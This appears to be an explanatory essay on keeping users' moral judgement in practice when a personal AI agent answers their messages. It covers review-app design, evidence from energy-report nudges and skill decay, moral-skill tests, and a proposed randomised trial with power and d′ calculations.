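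Even so, two of their suggestions would suit a review app. One is to watch for long runs of approvals. After twenty confirmations in a row, the app could hide the agent's answer to the next case and ask Ruth for hers. The other is to show reviewers how their own approval rate has changed, alongside what happened afterwards. Ruth might see that she confirmed 60% of refusals in January and 95% in April, and that two of the people she turned down have stopped writing.

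### Energy reports that went on working

Fading isn't inevitable. Many American electricity companies post customers a home energy report, which compares a household's use with its neighbours' and suggests ways to save. In *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, Allcott and Rogers (2014) studied three of these programmes, which ran for four to five years and randomly assigned 234,000 households to get the reports or not.

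One company's meters recorded daily use, so the researchers could see what happened between reports. After each of the first four reports, households quickly cut their use by about 0.19 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly what three old-fashioned light bulbs use in an hour, but then their use rose again. Among households that got a report every three months, the new saving would have disappeared in just over three months without another report.

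After the fourth report, the immediate reaction was only about a fifth as large, but the total saving kept growing into the second year, when it reached about 3% of electricity use. Judging the programme by the immediate reactions would have made it look like a failure. The companies then stopped sending reports to some randomly chosen households. Those households' savings shrank by 10% to 20% a year, and households that still got reports saved 50% to 60% more than those that didn't.

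The result has held up in newer programmes. *Home Energy Reports Deliver Real Savings* (2026), by ACEEE, which promotes energy efficiency, reviewed evaluations from 2016 to 2025 and found that the reports change behaviour at about the same rate as when they began. Average electricity savings in the evaluations published in 2023 and 2024 ranged from 0.31% to 2.29%.

For a review app, it matters what makes an effect last. A household that receives energy reports might keep saving because its members have formed a habit, or because they once bought better light bulbs. *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?* (Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by looking at nearly 140,000 households that moved during 38 experiments. When a family moved out, its reports stopped and its habits left with it, but the bulbs and draught-proofing presumably stayed. An estimated 52% of the long-term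 saving remained in the building. This estimate assumes that people left such things behind and that the new residents of homes that had and hadn't received reports had similar habits.

So equipment that people installed probably accounts for about half of one of the best-known lasting effects of repeated messages. Brandon and colleagues use this to explain why the effects of similar messages about charitable giving, saving, tax and voting ended when the messages did, since people can rarely install anything that would sustain those behaviors.

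After one uncomfortable Sunday in February, Ruth might change the weeknight rule so that the agent always asks her about family. Like a newly installed light bulb, that instruction would keep working for years without further attention, and her cousin would be better off. But Ruth's moral skill would stay the same or decline even as the agent's behaviour improved, and a company that counted better decisions a year later would still report a success.

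### How often a skill needs practice

Even a builder who keeps Ruth's attention has to decide how much practice to give her. Research on other skills suggests which abilities fade first, but not how often to practise moral ones. A meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues (1998) found that people lose more of a skill the longer they go without using it, and more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. The pilots studied by Casner and colleagues fit that pattern, since their thinking skills suffered more than their hand-flying, and moral skill may fit it too.

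The rate of decay is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on how well a person learned the skill. Ruth has had decades of practice at family life but almost none at deciding about her father's care.

Aviation has fixed practice intervals. In the United States, pilots generally may not carry passengers unless they have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. A builder can't apply that rule to moral decisions, because it relies on one landing exercising much of what the next will require. Refusing three routine invitations would do little to prepare Ruth for telling her father that he can't live alone.

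Ruth's practice may be spread thinly. Three judge-first prompts a week make 156 a year, and if she answers half of them, she practises on 78 cases. Divided evenly among six kinds of decision, such as invitations, donations, favours, work, her father and strangers, that is 13 of each, or one every four weeks. This may be plenty if moral skill is general, because all 78 would count towards the same ability. If the skill is specific to each kind of decision, one case a month may be too few, especially for a kind she is still learning. The app could prompt her less often about situations she faces every day anyway and more often about those the agent has almost entirely taken over.

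### What each remedy would change

Suppose that three months after launch, half of the users still open the record, and that they read half of its entries. The share of reportable decisions that users see is then:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25%

The average is 25% because half of the users see none of the decisions and the other half see every second one. It also includes entries that people read without thinking about them. If people properly consider two out of every five entries they read, users judge on average only 0.25 × 0.4, or 10%, of the decisions.

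The table applies five remedies to the 25%. The gain from varied form uses the ratio from the security-warning experiment, and the other changes are guesses.

| Remedy | Assumed change after three months | Share of decisions seen | Evidence that it keeps people involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% open the record and read 50% of it | 25% | – |
| Fewer prompts | The app lists only half of the decisions; 60% open the record and read 80% of it | 24% | Mixed |
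| Varied form | 50% open the record and read 69% of it | 35% | A three-week experiment with warnings |
| Prompts tied to changes in the user's life | In one week out of ten, 80% open the record and read 80% of it | 29% | Timing of changes in dynamic consent |
| Periods without automation | In one week out of ten, users make all the decisions themselves | 32.5% | Only the analogy with other skills |
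| Discussion with other people | 70% open the record and read 50% of it | 35% | Very indirect |

Asking less often helps people judge more of the decisions only if they use the time saved to consider a larger share of the entries they read. Otherwise, the decisions that never reach the list offset any gain in attention. If the shorter list gave people time to consider four out of five entries they read, they would judge 0.24 × 0.8, or about 19%, of the decisions, nearly twice as many as before. There is reason to doubt that they would use the time that way. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that people who could set standing rules for an agent still approved most of its overreaching actions when asked, although they answered only about 11 prompts on average, against 18 for people who had to decide on every action.

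The energy programmes suggest that a better way to ask less of people is to start with frequent reviews and cut back later. Allcott and Rogers calculate that repeating the reports at first and then sending them less often could be more than three times as cost-effective as sending a single round. But at one of the three companies, savings began to shrink slightly after it cut the reports to two a year. Ruth's app might schedule a ten-minute review every Sunday for two months and every second Sunday after that, and go back to weekly if her answers get worse.

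Varying the form has the strongest experimental support, but the experiment lasted three weeks and measured whether people followed a rule they already knew. A prompt that changes colour may get Ruth to look at it without giving her anything to think about. Varying her task would make more sense. One week she could answer before seeing the agent's reply, and the next she could search an unranked list for the decision she likes least. Neither kind of variation can help the half who have stopped opening the record.

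Prompts tied to events could bring some people back to review their choices. In the Australian screening project, 42 people changed their choices within a week of getting their test results, and 43 did so after they were emailed a warning that the website would close and their choices would become final. Haas and colleagues saw no such activity after a widely reported data breach at a telecommunications company. People seem to have responded more to personal news and a deadline than to news about the world. But these events were not randomly assigned, and only a small fraction of the 18,212 participants responded to them.

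The overall gain in the table is also small, at four percentage points, because such weeks are rare. They may still be the most useful weeks for review, since Ruth's old instructions are most likely to be wrong when her life changes. If her son leaves home, the app could ask whether she still wants her weeknights free. It should wait longer before asking anything after her father's diagnosis, when a list of questions could feel callous.

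Of the five remedies, a period without automation gives the most complete practice. For one week in ten, the agent would deliver Ruth's messages but leave her to answer them, so she would have to notice any moral issue, decide what to do and write the reply herself. The estimate in the table assumes that she answers everything. She might instead let the messages pile up until the agent comes back, and other people could then wait a week for a reply. Starting with one kind of decision, such as family invitations, would reduce that risk. The week would also show how she copes without the agent, which the other four remedies can't do.

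Discussion might help with all three kinds of fading. If Ruth's sister rings every month to talk through two or three decisions, Ruth has a reason to open the record and read it properly, and she can't satisfy her sister by tapping "confirm". The dynamic consent study provides only weak evidence for this. All 132 people who sat with a researcher during enrolment answered the optional questions, and they chose "unsure" less often than people who enrolled alone. But the system also took them to those questions automatically, and helping someone with a form is very different from arguing with her about a moral decision.

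The sister would have other advantages over software. She knows the cousin, she remembers what Ruth said last month, and she may be annoyed if Ruth gives the same excuse again. But she might share Ruth's blind spots or have a grudge of her own. The cousin wrote to Ruth alone, so before the app offers to share an entry, it should let Ruth remove the message and describe the situation in her own words. Describing it would also give her practice.

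## Testing whether an app preserves moral skill

Suppose a researcher collects four figures on Ruth's first year with the app:

| Outcome | What the researcher counts | Ruth's result |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the app | Sundays on which she opened the record | 40 of 52 |
| Decisions changed | Refusals, gifts and messages she reversed or rewrote | 30 |
| Fit with her values | Decisions that match what she says she would have done, before she sees the agent's answer | 46 of 50, up from 38 |
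| Moral skill | New messages in which she notices what matters, with the agent switched off | 21 of 40, down from 27 |

The first three would look good in an advertisement, but Ruth has got worse at judging without help. A well-chosen instruction to the agent could explain the better fit.

App use and the number of changed decisions are also ambiguous measures, because either can fall for good or bad reasons. There is a limit to how well an agent can fit Ruth's answers, because she doesn't always agree with herself. If she answers the same 50 questions two weeks apart and gives the same answer to only 45, an agent that matches 46 of her answers can hardly do better.

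Only the last figure bears directly on moral skill, and it is only as good as the test behind it.

### Four kinds of test

| Test | What Ruth would do | Part of moral skill it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Defining Issues Test | Rank ready-made considerations about a dilemma | Judging |
| Moral sensitivity questionnaire | Say how far she agrees with statements about herself | Her own opinion of how well she notices |
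| Realistic cases | Answer a set of messages in her own words | Noticing and judging |
| Cheating task | Report a result that earns her money if she lies | Acting |

The Defining Issues Test is based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that people's moral reasoning develops from self-interest, through respect for rules, to principles they could defend to anyone. The current version, described in *Validity study using factor analyses on the Defining Issues Test-2* (Choi, Han and colleagues, 2020), has five stories. For each story, people rate 12 considerations and rank the four most important. One consideration is whether a doctor who gives a fatal overdose is bound by the same laws as everyone else. People score higher if they put considerations based on principle above those based on self-interest or existing rules.

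The test is fairly reliable. Choi and colleagues calculated a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84 from the answers of American undergraduates. Alpha measures how closely the answers to a test's questions correlate, and its maximum is 1. *To kill or not to kill* (Ni, Burns and colleagues, 2023), a review of tests that involve life-and-death decisions, lists correlations of 0.71 to 0.81 between people's first scores on the original version and their scores when they retook it two to four years later.

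A trial also needs a test that detects change. Ni and colleagues found no proper evidence on this in the validation studies they reviewed. But *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* reports a decline in the scores of medical students who took the test repeatedly, so scores can evidently fall. Repeating the test may also raise scores. In one study Ni and colleagues reviewed, students who had taken the test three times scored higher than those who had taken it twice. A trial should therefore give every group the test the same number of times.

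Critics object to the theory behind the test. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgement comes mostly from intuition and emotion, and that people find reasons for it afterwards. Scores rise steeply with education, and liberals score higher than conservatives, which casts doubt on the test as a measure of moral maturity. Ni and colleagues rate the test as sound within its limits but don't consider it a gold standard.

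The test lists the considerations for Ruth to put in order, so her score could stay the same even if she lost the habit of noticing them herself.

Moral sensitivity questionnaires are supposed to measure whether people notice moral issues. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *The psychometric properties of instruments measuring ethical sensitivity in nursing*, reviewed 29 studies of 11 such instruments. Nearly all the evidence on reliability was inconclusive, and no study had examined whether scores change when a nurse's sensitivity does. Most of the instruments ask nurses how far they agree with statements about themselves, but people are poor judges of what they overlook.

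### Building a test from realistic cases

The best main outcome measure for a trial would probably be a test made of realistic messages, though researchers would have to build and check it themselves. Ruth would get an inbox of 40 messages addressed to an invented person, and a page about that person's family, job and commitments. Researchers would not mention ethics when they asked her to deal with the inbox. Twenty messages might contain something that matters morally, such as a friend's offhand remark that she has stopped sleeping. The other 20 would be routine.

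Some of the material could come from existing sets of everyday dilemmas. Wolff used twenty in a dissertation on moral advice and found that both selfish and altruistic advice changed people's decisions, whether it came from a person or an AI. This is another reason to keep all advice out of the test. For Ruth's son, researchers might borrow from *The influence of moral reasoning on adolescent decision-making and stress responses*, which put teenagers into social conflicts in virtual reality.

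Scoring is the hard part, because thoughtful people disagree about what Ruth should do. One solution is to score which features of a message she responds to, not her decision. For each message, a panel of people with different moral and political views would list the features that any decent answer has to take into account, leaving out any they couldn't agree on. Two raters who don't know which group Ruth is in would then check whether her reply takes those features into account. She could decline the friend's invitation and still get full marks if she asked about the sleeplessness.

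Before the trial, the researchers should give a few hundred people two versions of the test, two weeks apart. Ni and colleagues consider a reliability of 0.70 adequate, so a version below that needs more or better messages. People should take the test under supervision, because anyone taking it alone at home can paste the messages into a chatbot.

A good score still wouldn't show that Ruth behaves well. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, thought it unclear whether answers to hypothetical dilemmas reflect what people would really do, so they had participants choose between giving one mouse an electric shock and letting five others receive it. Participants didn't know that the shock was fake. A trial could include a milder choice that also seems real, such as whether to stay ten minutes longer, unpaid, to help another participant.

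### What cheating tasks measure

Cheating tasks record conduct, but how much of it depends on moral skill is unclear. In the common die-roll task, people roll in private. *Beyond attention* used 25 rolls, each with a 50% chance of winning £1. An honest person would get 17 or more wins about 5% of the time, so a high reported total doesn't prove that a particular person lied. Researchers can only compare a group's total with what chance would produce.

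Other tasks identify individual liars. Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024), in *How often do you cheat?*, asked people to find the differences within 80 pairs of pictures, 40 of which were identical. Someone who claimed to have solved an identical pair was either lying or mistaken, and honest mistakes are a known weakness of tasks that depend on ability. Across this task and two physical ones, the 63 participants were fairly consistent in how much they cheated. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small group of students, most of them studying sport.

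The choice of task also affects the result. *The Effects of Extrinsic Values on Unethical Decision Making and Behaviour* cites a meta-analysis in which people lied significantly more about die rolls than about how many number puzzles they had solved.

A deeper problem is that people can cheat more or less without any change in their moral skill. *Beyond attention* reports that methylphenidate, a stimulant, made healthy adults more honest, presumably without teaching them anything about honesty. In *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, people who had obeyed a rule that cost them money tended to report lower die rolls a week later, a sign of less cheating. The correlation was modest (−0.29), but it suggests that the die-roll task partly measures willingness to follow rules.

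### The experiment that Lazar's group proposed

Lazar's group planned to use a cheating task to test whether automation causes moral deskilling. Its project description for the Templeton World Charity Foundation outlines the idea in one sentence:

1. Participants take part in an activity that involves moral decisions.
2. Some make the decisions themselves, some have them partly automated, and some have them entirely automated.
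3. Everyone then does another task on which they can cheat.
4. The researchers compare how much each group cheats.

*Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes experiments in which people cheated through a machine. In this test, people no longer have the machine when they get the chance to cheat, so any difference must come from the earlier activity's effect on them. This makes it a better test of the deskilling argument.

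But more cheating after full automation wouldn't show that people had lost a moral skill, because an hour is too short to lose one. It might show that people who have just left moral decisions to a machine are less alert to the next one, which would still be worth knowing. A finding of no difference would also be hard to interpret. People who had made all the decisions themselves might be tired, or feel entitled to cheat a little, and either could make them cheat more and hide a real effect. Researchers could reduce these problems by having people delegate for several weeks, and by testing what they notice as well as whether they cheat.

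There is no public sign that the group ran the experiment. The 2026 *Curriculum Vitae* of Lazar, the project's director, doesn't list it, and the CV of Schuster, its postdoctoral researcher, lists philosophical articles. *Templeton World Charity Foundation*, a page by Lazar's research group, MINT Lab, mentions only a philosophy paper as output. One of the project's four other senior members may have run the experiment without publishing it, or published it separately. Lazar has since worked on moral competence in machines. For example, *Discerning What Matters*, written with Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, assesses language models.

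A limited search found no published trial of a review app with moral skill as its outcome. Žnidarič and colleagues reviewed research on moral deskilling, and the only study they describe that has original data was a classroom study without random assignment.

### A trial with three groups

A trial that could settle the matter would start with adults who want a personal agent but have never let one answer their messages. After an unaided test, the researchers would randomly assign each person to one of three groups, or arms, for a year:

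- **No automation.** The software sorts and delivers messages, but people answer them and make their own decisions.
- **Automation alone.** The agent decides as Ruth's does, with an ordinary activity log and no review prompts.
- **Automation with the review app.** The same agent decides, and people also get the decision record and the prompts.

Everyone would retake the unaided test after one month and again after one year, with new messages each time. Because some versions of the test might be harder than others, the researchers would give them to different people in different orders.

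A builder may be tempted to leave out the first arm, since few customers want an agent that decides nothing. But without it, nobody could tell whether there had been a loss to prevent:

| Scores after a year | What they would suggest |
|---|---|
| All three arms about equal | Delegating did no measurable harm, and the app made no difference to skill |
| Automation alone lower than the other two | Delegating weakened moral skill, and the app prevented it |
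| Both automated arms lower than no automation, by about the same amount | Delegating weakened moral skill, and the app didn't help |
| Review app higher than the other two | The app taught people something, but it had no loss to prevent |

The last result is moral upskilling. A company might reasonably advertise it, but not as protection against deskilling. The researchers should also check that people in the review arm haven't just absorbed the app's opinions. Teng and colleagues found that a short conversation with a chatbot could still affect moral ratings two weeks later, so a panel should look for a consistent slant in the prompts before the trial starts.

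The one-month test is mainly meant to catch changes in effort, which can appear long before a skill fades. To separate lost effort from lost skill, each test could have two halves. In the first, people simply deal with the inbox. In the second, the researchers ask them to look for anything that matters morally and pay them for being careful. If people with the agent do worse only in the first half, they can still notice moral issues but have stopped trying to. If they do worse in both, a loss of skill is more likely.

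Some people in the first arm will install another company's agent during the year. The researchers should record this but keep those people in their assigned arm, because excluding them would probably leave an unusual group. Teenagers need a separate trial, because if they were pooled with adults, the adults' steady scores could hide a failure to learn among the teenagers.

### How many people it needs

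The number of participants needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. A sensible target is 0.2 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it. That change is small for one person but important for a product with millions of users.

For a comparison of two equal arms, the number of people in each is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 393

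The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the app did nothing, the trial would still show a significant difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2. Three arms of 393 come to 1,179 people.

If 60% of participants drop out, which is plausible given how quickly people abandon apps, only about 157 would remain in each arm and the power would fall to about 43%. To finish with 393 per arm, the researchers would have to start with about 983 per arm (393 ÷ 0.4), or 2,949 in all.

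Testing people before the trial can reduce these numbers, because researchers can then adjust for people's initial skill. If the first and last scores correlate at 0.7, each arm needs only about 201 people at the end, or 503 at the start. An unreliable test raises the numbers again, because random error in the scores makes the same real difference harder to detect.

To claim that the app preserves moral skill, researchers have to show that any loss in the review arm, compared with the arm without automation, is too small to matter. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a tiny trial would probably find none even if people in the review arm had lost skill. With 393 people in each arm and equal average scores, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.14 to 0.14 standard deviations, so the researchers could rule out a loss of 0.2.

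### People who drop out

Recruiting more people makes up for the numbers lost to dropout but doesn't remove the bias dropout can cause. Suppose the app has no effect on moral skill, but people who care little about moral questions find its prompts irritating and leave. If those who stay already had moral skill 0.3 standard deviations above average, and dropout in the other arms is unrelated to skill, the app will appear to have raised moral skill by more than the trial was designed to detect.

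The best protection against bias from dropouts is to keep testing participants who stop using the app. Someone who deletes it in March can still take the test in December. The researchers should pay people for taking the tests and not for opening the app, since paying for use would keep people reviewing decisions who would otherwise have stopped. They should then compare everyone by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used what they were given. This measures the effect of offering people the app, including those who forget or ignore it.

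Some people will miss the final test. The researchers can estimate their scores from their earlier tests and the scores of similar participants, then check how far below those estimates the missing scores would have to fall to change the conclusion. If the app's advantage disappears when the missing people in the app group score 0.1 standard deviations below their estimates, the result is fragile. If it takes a full standard deviation, dropout probably doesn't explain the advantage.

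### Planted decisions and d′

A trial can also plant mistakes in an agent's work to measure how well people check it. Someone who objected to everything would catch every mistake, so a measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime") also takes account of objections to sound decisions.

We can think of each entry as giving Ruth a stronger or weaker sense that something is wrong. Bad decisions tend to give her a stronger sense of this than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap, so she has to choose how strong it must be before she objects. If her impressions of bad decisions and of sound ones form bell curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between their centres, in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, she can't tell bad decisions from sound ones.

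d′ = z(share of bad decisions flagged) − z(share of sound decisions flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A share of 50% gives 0, and one of 84% gives about 1. Suppose Ruth and her sister each read a record with 10 planted bad decisions and 90 sound ones:

| | Ruth | Her sister |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions flagged | 6 of 10 (z = 0.25) | 3 of 10 (z = −0.52) |
| Sound decisions flagged | 9 of 90 (z = −1.28) | 2 of 90 (z = −2.01) |
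| d′ | 1.53 | 1.49 |

Ruth and her sister are almost equally good at telling bad decisions from good ones, but her sister needs to feel surer before she objects. Counting only the bad decisions each one catches therefore makes Ruth look twice as good. The sister's reluctance still matters because she lets seven bad decisions through, but she may need encouragement to speak up more than practice at noticing.

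Ten planted decisions are too few to judge one person. Ruth's d′ was 1.53, but it would have been 1.81 if she had caught one more and 1.28 if she had caught one fewer. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 2.4, so a second test could easily miss a serious decline or seem to show one that hadn't happened. If she caught all ten, the formula would give infinity, and researchers would have to adjust the count to get a usable figure. Halving the uncertainty would take about 40 planted decisions among 360 sound ones, more than anyone would read with care. Across several hundred people, most of the random error averages out, so ten planted decisions per person can be enough to compare arms.

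Only one arm of the trial has a review app, so all participants should check the same record, about an invented person whose instructions and values they have read. The researchers can then make sure that the 90 decisions counted as sound really are. Ruth's own record would include some real mistakes by the agent, and spotting them would lower her d′. Checking is still the narrower skill that Vallor associated with supervisors, so d′ should be secondary to the inbox test.

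### Whether it is fair to plant bad decisions

Researchers could test Ruth on an invented person's record without deceiving her, but they wouldn't learn how carefully she reads her own record on an ordinary Sunday. To learn that, they would have to plant false entries in her real record, and she might spend an evening believing that her agent had insulted a friend.

Psychologists do deceive participants when they can't otherwise get an answer. Leisge and colleagues, who had approval from a university ethics committee, told their participants that the study was about visual perception. But those participants were in a laboratory for a limited time and knew they were in an experiment. Ruth relies on her record to know what has been said in her name, and the friend never agreed to take part.

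A reasonable compromise is to tell people when they join that some entries will be invented, without saying which or when. This will probably make them more watchful, so their catch rates will be higher than those of ordinary users. The false entries should never reach a real person, and they should avoid illness, death and serious quarrels. The app should also reveal each one before Ruth leaves the screen, whether or not she caught it, so that she doesn't ring a friend to apologise for something that never happened.

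Telling Ruth that some entries are fake can itself do harm. She may later see a real, cruel reply to her cousin, assume it is another test and ignore it. The app should therefore plant entries only during a short period that she has agreed to, and when that period ends, tell her that every later entry is real.
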